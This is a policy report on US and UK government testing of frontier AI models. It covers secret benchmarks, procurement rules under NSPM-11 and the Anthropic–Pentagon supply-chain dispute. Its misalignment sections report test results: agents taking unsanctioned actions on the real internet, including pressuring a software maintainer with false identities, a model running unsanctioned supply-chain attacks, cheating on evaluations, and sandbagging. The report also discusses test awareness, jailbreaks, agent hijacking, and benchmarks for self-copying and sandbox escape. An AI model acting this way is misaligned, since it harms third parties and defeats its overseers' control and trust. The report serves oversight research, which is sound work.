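Some tests have to be secret, most clearly those involving nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Most of a developer's staff therefore cannot see the correct answers to the most important questions. If a model describes a way to make a bomb smaller, they cannot tell whether it would work.

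Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The experts question Anthropic's models, check the answers against what they know, and give the company only broad measures and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results. A public report that identified a model's one correct answer among 50 wrong ones would show a weapon-maker which answer to use.

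The partnership has also used secret knowledge to create a safeguard that works outside classified settings. The agency drew up a list of signs that distinguish a dangerous conversation from, for example, a student's questions about reactors, and kept the list general enough to share with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. People without clearance can check how well the classifier follows the list, but not whether the list contains the right signs.

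Secrecy helps with cyber tests too. A benchmark might include unpatched flaws in widely used software, and publishing it would give attackers a list of targets. Secrecy also makes the scores more reliable. If developers could see the tasks, they might train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a higher score would no longer show greater skill at hacking in general.

### What secrecy costs

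The threshold determines which models the government reviews, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials set it sensibly or apply it consistently across companies. Suppose the benchmark has 100 separate tasks and a model must complete 50 to be covered. A model with a 47% chance of completing each task would reach the threshold by luck about 31% of the time. If the testers ran the benchmark twice and used the better score, the chance would rise to about 52%. A model's designation could therefore depend on a procedural choice that outsiders cannot see.

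Officials could favour a company by testing its model less often than a rival's, or by quietly raising a threshold that its model was about to cross. There is no public evidence that they have done either, but secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Hickok, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares the process with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields the government publishes at least some of its criteria or keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. Under the order, a developer will presumably learn its own model's score, although its staff may need security clearances to do so. Smaller companies, researchers and journalists will not learn how officials set the threshold. Hickok also objects to an intelligence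 agency helping to decide which organisations get the most capable models first, and she doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify the AI systems they use.

Hickok notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress can still demand information and hold hearings, so some oversight remains. But Hickok was largely right to expect that freedom-of-information requests about the classified benchmark would fail, and the government has since been almost as unwilling to release the unclassified framework.

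### How much needs to be secret?

The government has two good arguments for secrecy. The first, which Hickok herself accepts, is that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The second is that few companies would volunteer if competitors could read what they disclose. Developers are handing over unreleased products, and the Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask probing questions about model design and training data. The order therefore provides for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property.

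Neither argument justifies withholding the whole framework. According to Protect Democracy's filing, a White House official told Axios that the framework is unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That statement describes what the White House intends to do without giving a reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

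Officials could safely publish much of the procedure, including how many times they run the benchmark, how long a designation takes and how they choose trusted partners, without revealing any tasks. The case for publishing the threshold is less clear. An adversary would learn very little from a threshold such as "completes 50 of 100 tasks" if the tasks remain secret, but announcing that a particular model has crossed it would show thieves which weights to steal. Officials therefore have a good reason to delay publishing individual results until the model is on sale, when its abilities will be widely known anyway.

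The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes independent assessors for the parts of testing that must remain classified. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's role, because other agencies help design the benchmark. However, none of them can overrule the director's final determination.

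Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu models this on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

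The proposal would help catch technical errors. An assessor could repeat the 100-task test, notice that one company had received two attempts, and report this without exposing the tasks. Liu concedes that another layer of assessment takes time and resources, which matters if the whole review lasts only 30 days. A more serious problem is that these centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The Defense Department would pay them to check decisions by the NSA, which is part of the same department. They could better resist political pressure if they also sent their classified findings directly to Congress.

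## Misuse and misalignment in government testing: what is measured

The NSA's classified benchmark measures capability, but judging misalignment also requires propensity tests, which check whether a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Governments have published many capability results but only a few propensity results. Most of the public propensity results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests American models with their developers' consent.

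### One network, tested both ways

Testers might build a simulated company network. To test capability, they switch off the safeguards that would block an attack, tell the model to take control of the research department's servers, and count how often it succeeds. To test propensity, they give the same model the same network and tools but ask it to report how much storage each department uses. The research department's figures are on a server the model has no permission to open, and the employee who could give permission is away until Monday. The testers count how often the model breaks in instead of reporting that the figures are missing.

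Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs where testers tell it to break in, and tries to break in unprompted during 0.1% of ordinary jobs. If its unprompted attempts succeed as often as its instructed ones, 100,000 ordinary jobs will produce about 100 attempts and 90 break-ins. The chance of harm per job is the propensity (0.1%) multiplied by the capability (90%), or 0.09%.

A capability test covers most of what evaluators need to know about misuse, because a criminal who misuses the model supplies the intention. They also need to know whether the criminal can get access to the model and past its safeguards. Misalignment risk depends on both how well the model can break in and how often it would try to on its own, and the test measures only the first. A model that scores 90% could commit no break-ins in 100,000 jobs, or it could commit 90,000.

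Propensity is also harder to measure. Testers can usually raise a capability score towards some maximum by working harder, for example by giving the model more time. Propensity has no such maximum, and it can rise or fall with the task's wording, its difficulty or signs that the model is being watched.

### Hacking tests

UK AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, the second model to do so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. It averaged 71.4% on separate expert-level hacking tasks, so its skill at single tasks overstated its chance of completing a whole attack.

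UK AISI built harder networks than The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. It spent five months on one of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

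UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

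Safeguards on a commercial model protect the public only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In summer 2026, UK AISI found that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model that matches GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would appear in early 2027.

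### CAISI's published results

CAISI's best-known publications compare Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This result measures safeguards against misuse and does not measure what either country's models do unprompted.

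The same report covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models.

Hijacking scores depend heavily on the testers' effort, so a low score can make an agent look safer than it is. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the testers' strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

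UK AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. UK AISI published the results in July 2026, about a month after White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments.

### Measuring help with biology

A hacking test can let the model act alone, but someone making a biological weapon still has to do physical work in a laboratory. The relevant measure for biological misuse is therefore uplift, or how much better people do with a model than without it. The research organisation Active Site measured uplift in a randomised trial run from June to August 2025 and published in 2026. Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet.

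Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about later models or people who already have laboratory training. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

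A trial of this kind also takes longer than the 30 days the White House order allows. Testers can question a model about biology in that time, but they have to guess how much its answers would help someone in a laboratory.

### What testers have found about misalignment

At the end of 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that UK AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it had tested. UK AISI observed such behaviour in its own tests seven months later.

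UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve simulated hacking challenges. The testers had given the models live internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

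| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages aren't reliable measures of propensity. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The test also wasn't designed to measure propensity, since UK AISI had told the agents to attack something, though it hadn't told them to attack real people.

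The testers' mistakes are a stronger reason for scepticism. Some prompts led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. UK AISI wrote in its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. But UK AISI also found that agents behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The July runs show that the behaviour can happen, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

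UK AISI then built a simulated test for this behaviour, so that no real organisation was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other targets after the testers rewrote the instructions to make the permitted ones explicit.

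The model's conduct varied somewhat within the 29.2% figure. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. The rate also depends on the set-up. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay, cites a figure of up to 12% from UK AISI's testing when the limits on internet use were ambiguous.

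OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both results could be right, because a model can behave better in an office and worse during a hacking exercise, so buyers and governments should not treat good behaviour in ordinary work as evidence about a different kind of task. Another essay, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes the same objection to broad claims about alignment that rest on tests of everyday use.

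Capability scores can't substitute for tests of misalignment. UK AISI found that every frontier model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations without any prompting. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating, which depended substantially on how the developer had trained it. Cheating also makes capability scores less trustworthy, because a model may appear to have solved a task that it got around.

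### Is loss of control part of the testers' job?

When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control was not among the examples, but the list was not exhaustive. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) summarise CAISI's role as testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The government has not published its agreements with developers in full, and its announcements do not single out loss of control. These terms probably allow CAISI to test for misalignment but do not clearly require it.

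The American government text closest to this subject is the guidance on uninstructed AI agents that CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and two security agencies published in October 2026. According to National Law Review, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, so the definition excludes hijacked agents. The guidance therefore separates misalignment from misuse more clearly than the White House order does.

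The October guidance also applies before release, because the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents. It advises them to assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. These steps are useful, but they leave developers to monitor their own models and do not commit the government to testing how those models tend to behave.

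UK AISI has a broader remit. Its May 2025 research agenda covers autonomous systems as well as cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse, and lists alignment and control among the solutions it works on. The institute has since tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and has tried to defeat the systems frontier companies use to monitor their own models. By February 2026 it had helped assemble £27 million for outside research on alignment, more than CAISI's annual budget. The British government had changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, so a security body can evidently study misalignment if its government gives it the job and the money.

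Secrecy limits this comparison. Outsiders do not know whether the NSA's benchmark includes ordinary jobs in which an attack is merely possible, whether CAISI measures propensity in the evaluations it no longer publishes, or what rate of unsanctioned behaviour, if any, American officials would consider too high. CAISI has published nothing comparable to UK AISI's figures on unsanctioned attacks, but it may have such figures.

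### Why 30 days is short for a propensity test

Rare behaviour takes many runs to rule out. If a model attacks in none of 100 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attack. If each run took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the runs would cost about $5 million in total, half of CAISI's annual budget. Finishing within 30 days would require about 640 copies of the model running day and night. The result would apply only to situations similar to the test.

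A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would pass all 30,000 runs. Clues that it is being tested can be hard to remove. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an AI agent in a closed test environment and trying to hide from the agent where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

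Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more often in UK AISI's simulation because it thought nothing was real, and the institute considers this kind of awareness the main limitation of its findings. But a model that attacks only when it believes the targets are fake is still dangerous if it can be wrong about them. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation when it was actually connected to the internet.

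Some behaviour appears only over long tasks. The unsanctioned activity in July went on from the 25th to the 28th before UK AISI noticed it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Thirty days of testing is much better than one, but it allows a tester to do only four week-long tasks in a row. If the developer retrains the model to fix a problem, the testers have to measure its propensities again.

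The timing of pre-release reviews is a bigger problem than their length. A review just before release is sensibly timed for misuse by the public, but too late for misalignment during internal deployment. UK AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident and warned about capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore wants less reliance on pre-release tests and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

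### How far capability limits contain a misaligned model

Tests designed with criminals and spies in mind can also partly test for misalignment, without anyone having to work out what the model would choose to do. A model that cannot break into a network when experts tell it to, with its safeguards off, is unlikely to break in on its own initiative. If its capability is close to zero, its propensity hardly matters. UK AISI has developed this reasoning into a template for arguing that a system is safe because it cannot do serious harm. It has also built tests of whether models can copy themselves (RepliBench) or escape a closed environment (SandboxEscapeBench).

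The argument worked fairly well for hacking until 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in July, but it never solved Zero Energy, which gave some reason to think it could not take over a well-defended network. GPT-6 Astra then solved Zero Energy every time it finished a run. Once a model can reliably do the harmful thing, the capability test can only serve as a warning about misalignment, so developers and governments have to rely on propensity tests and containment.

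The warning is still valuable because a single capability result can trigger protection against both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model has reached the "critical" level of hacking capability in the company's safety framework. It says that such a model needs safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as before release. The White House order could use the NSA's threshold in the same way if it required a propensity test for models that cross it, but it does not.

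A model's failure on a capability test may also not be reassuring. UK AISI describes its Zero Energy results as the models' minimum capabilities, but putting a limit on the harm they could do requires knowing their maximum capabilities. A developer's internal agents may have more time and computing power than testers can provide. They may also work together, and a test that runs one agent at a time would underestimate what such a group could do. In July, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge.

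A model could also hide what it can do, which testers call sandbagging. In a 2025 UK AISI exercise, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team tried to identify them using ten methods. The second team could not reliably tell which models were holding back. Further training on the test task brought out the hidden skill, but this requires deeper access to a model than testers usually have. Sandbagging would make the bounding argument least reliable for the kind of model it is supposed to contain, though there is no good evidence that a frontier model has fooled government testers in this way.

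Most importantly, hacking is only one of the relevant skills. A model that already works inside a developer's systems could introduce subtle errors into safety research even if it had a mediocre score on the NSA's benchmark. Because of the set-up error in Zero Energy, UK AISI started the models further inside the network than planned. This made the test less like an attack by an outside criminal and more like an AI system working inside a company, although the models lacked the login credentials that a real internal agent would normally have.

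Testing for sabotage and autonomy as well as hacking would strengthen the bound for models that fail all the tests. Hacking skill no longer provides much of a bound for the most capable models of late 2026, and the public cannot know whether the US government tests for anything else that would provide one.

| Type of test | Published example | What it shows about misuse | What it shows about misalignment |
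|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed hacking | Zero Energy | What an attacker could do with the model | What the model could do if it tried, provided it did its best in the test |
| Resistance to malicious requests | CAISI's report on DeepSeek | How easily users can get past refusals | Very little |
| Agent hijacking | The US AI Safety Institute's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whether an attacker can turn an agent against its user | Very little, because the attacker gives the instructions |
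| Human uplift | The 2025 biology trial | How much the model helps people | Almost nothing |
| Self-copying and escape | RepliBench and SandboxEscapeBench | Whether a criminal could set a model running beyond anyone's control | Whether a misaligned model could get out |
| Unprompted behaviour in a simulation | UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra | Very little | How often the model oversteps in similar situations, if it does not recognise the test |
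| Monitoring of internal use | Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview | Whether staff misuse the model | How the model behaves in real work, but only after the risk has begun |

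## Defence procurement rules as a safety lever

Defence and intelligence agencies can regulate AI companies to some extent by refusing to buy models that fail tests. Officials who only test a model before release cannot stop the developer from releasing it.

### How a buyer regulates

Suppose the Army wants an AI agent to order spare parts. The Army first writes a requirement, for example that the agent must place orders only through one approved system. A contract clause makes this requirement binding and can add others, such as keeping logs and reporting any unauthorised action within a day. The Army tests the agent in simulated jobs before accepting it, and can reject it if it acts outside its authority.

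If the supplier later breaks the terms, the government can usually terminate the contract for default or for convenience. Termination for default means the supplier has failed to perform and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Termination for convenience requires no fault, but the government normally pays for the work already done.

Officials can regulate through procurement without a new statute, and they can write more exact terms than a legislature would. But this works only on companies that want the sale, and only if the buyer cares enough about safety to turn down a useful product.

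The Pentagon already uses contracts to control how its programmers use AI. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams writing proprietary software may use only approved AI services. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, providers must guarantee by contract that they will not train outside models on government data, and they must let officials audit and monitor use of the services. Those terms mainly protect the government's information, but the Pentagon could also use contracts to require developers to share their safety test results.

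### What NSPM-11 requires

The main text on buying AI for national security is NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026. Much of it is about speed, and it directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Section 2(c) requires reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI, and section 6 defines each term.

| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Misaligned behaviour it could catch |
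|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Behaviour that makes the system fail at its task |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | Behaviour that appears in unfamiliar settings and harms performance |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Pursuit of aims that nobody gave it |
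| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Any harmful behaviour that monitors notice in time |

Reliability and robustness are about performance, so an agent that finished every job and also copied files to an outside server could meet both definitions. Steerability and controllability are much closer to what misalignment researchers want. But a steerable system would also pursue an illegal objective if a commander gave it one, and NSPM-11 relies on the law and on commanders' accountability to prevent that.

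The memorandum sets no pass marks for any of the four qualities. Section 5(f) gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The memorandum neither requires nor rules out propensity tests. If the methods include them, purchasing rules will address misalignment more directly than the White House order's cyber benchmark does.

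NSPM-11 is less helpful on incidents. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or with lost or spilled data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. An agent that exceeded its authority while performing well would fit this definition poorly. The published sections also never use the term, so they create no duty to report incidents.

The memorandum's main penalty is in section 3(b), which requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency may grant a waiver of up to one year if national security requires the relationship, and its head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Waivers can cover testing, so the government could keep evaluating the models of a company it no longer buys from.

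An agency could use its power under section 3(b) against a company that repeatedly supplied systems nobody could control, because controllability is also one of the policies in section 2. People mostly read section 3(b) as a warning to companies that limit how the government uses their products.

### The clause against disabling a system

Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade, or materially modify such a system without federal knowledge and approval. The military reason is sound, because people may die if a unit's planning software stops working during an operation, whatever the supplier's motives.

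This is stricter than a promise not to interfere, because it limits what a company is able to do. The wording is also ambiguous. Small Wars Journal (2026) reads the words about federal approval as applying to both disabling and modifying. If they apply only to modifying, a company could not keep an off switch, even one that required an official's consent to use.

If a developer discovers that a model it sold to the Defense Department sometimes hides flaws in the code it writes, it can withdraw the model from its commercial customers the same day. But installing a corrected version in the department's systems would be a material modification, so the developer would have to notify the department and wait for approval. The text sets no time limit for a decision and no exception for emergencies. The department could switch the model off itself, since controllability requires the ability to take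 corrective action. But officials may hesitate if a mission depends on the model, and they probably cannot retrain it without the developer.

The danger of delay is inferred from what NSPM-11 leaves out. The memorandum allows an agency to approve a safety patch within minutes, or to approve certain kinds of patch in advance, and it does not stop a developer from warning its customer. A good contract could name officials who can approve a withdrawal at any hour and require the agency to keep an older, safer version ready, but one written in a hurry might only repeat the prohibition. Under such a contract, a developer that had already withdrawn one model might hesitate to withdraw a second, for fear that officials would see a pattern of conduct that justified ending its contracts.

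A procurement clause that prevents a developer from altering a fielded system on its own can also reduce the risk from misalignment, because a rogue employee, a thief with the company's passwords or a misaligned internal agent cannot alter the system through the developer either.

### Missed deadlines and the autonomous-weapons directive

NSPM-11 gave the Defense Department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that this version does not set specific testing protocols for AI. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026)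 argues that the directive's definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

No public report of a new version had appeared by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. Outsiders cannot easily check whether several of the other deadlines were met. One of these, also on 3 September, was for a classified annex. The standard test methods were due on 3 October, but agencies had to submit them for White House review and will publish them only "where appropriate".

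The department has meanwhile moved quickly to buy more autonomous systems. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the project will try out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. If the department signs large contracts before it revises the directive, it will have to add any new safety requirements to existing contracts, and suppliers can ask for more money to meet them.

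The department has also struggled to follow its existing rules. In 2021 it issued six tenets for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how they applied the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But a supplier has no duty to meet a requirement that is missing from the project's documents.

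Staffing partly explains the problem. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The tenets are also only a memo, as the review's director, Alissa Czyz, told KJZZ, and lack the force of a department instruction. NSPM-11 gives similar ideas presidential backing, but people still have to write the clauses and run the tests.

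### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified government networks. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes two exceptions the company later requested. It did not want Claude used in fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger troops and civilians. It also refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights.

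In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

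Hegseth relied on two statutes. One, in the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the two decisions separately and got opposite results.

On 27 August a federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute and permanently blocked the designation. The court found that the department had misused the statute and had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

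On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on FASCSA. The Department of War had argued that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found this concern reasonable and held that FASCSA does not require malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law does require it.

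The appeals court also rejected the idea that the department was punishing Anthropic for its public views, finding that it acted because the company refused a specific contract term. The court agreed that the department had skipped steps it should have taken before excluding a supplier, but considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

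Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request. A think tank aligned with President Trump opposed it, as did the government in a filing on 18 November. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the department can keep excluding Anthropic's products from its own systems and contracts.

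### What the dispute means for suppliers' own limits

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an elected government, supervised by courts and Congress, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. A private company that can veto some of them has power that no voter gave it. Anthropic can reply that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law has not caught up with the technology, and that the executive usually interprets the law first. Nguyen thinks that the question of who sets the limits is unresolved and that Congress should answer it.

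The limit on weapons depended largely on reliability, which NSPM-11 now requires. The department could have tested Anthropic's claim that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and a contract could have lifted the limit once a model passed. Testing could not have settled the surveillance dispute, because a reliable model makes mass surveillance easier.

Excluding Anthropic was also a stronger measure than declining to buy from it. The department could have ended the contract and used other suppliers, and by 1 May 2026 it had agreements to use models and services from eight technology companies on its classified systems. A FASCSA order can also make contractors remove Claude from their work for the department. The court accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available, but that is hard to believe when the department had so many other suppliers, at least where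 it could have replaced Claude.

The ruling could weaken safeguards in government versions of AI models. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its models and most offer updates, so the same reasoning could apply to any supplier whose model sometimes refuses requests. A company that wants government work now has a reason to train out refusals that officials might dislike. Those refusals also protect against misuse by officials, such as using AI to hold power illegally. This effect is a prediction about incentives, since the court did not order any company to remove its safeguards.

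The department could use the same legal power to strengthen safety. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the court may have extended a tool meant for hostile suppliers to domestic companies. If exclusion does not require malice, the department could arguably exclude a well-meaning developer whose training had produced a misaligned model. It could also refuse any model whose supplier had not set limits on autonomous action. A future administration could adopt this policy using the powers the current one has just defended, though a later one could reverse it just as easily.

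### How much buying power the Pentagon has

The four contracts of July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million. That is little money for the largest developers, whose reported revenue in 2026 runs to tens of billions of dollars a year. A $200 million contract is worth at most 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and a third of 1% for one that earns $60 billion.

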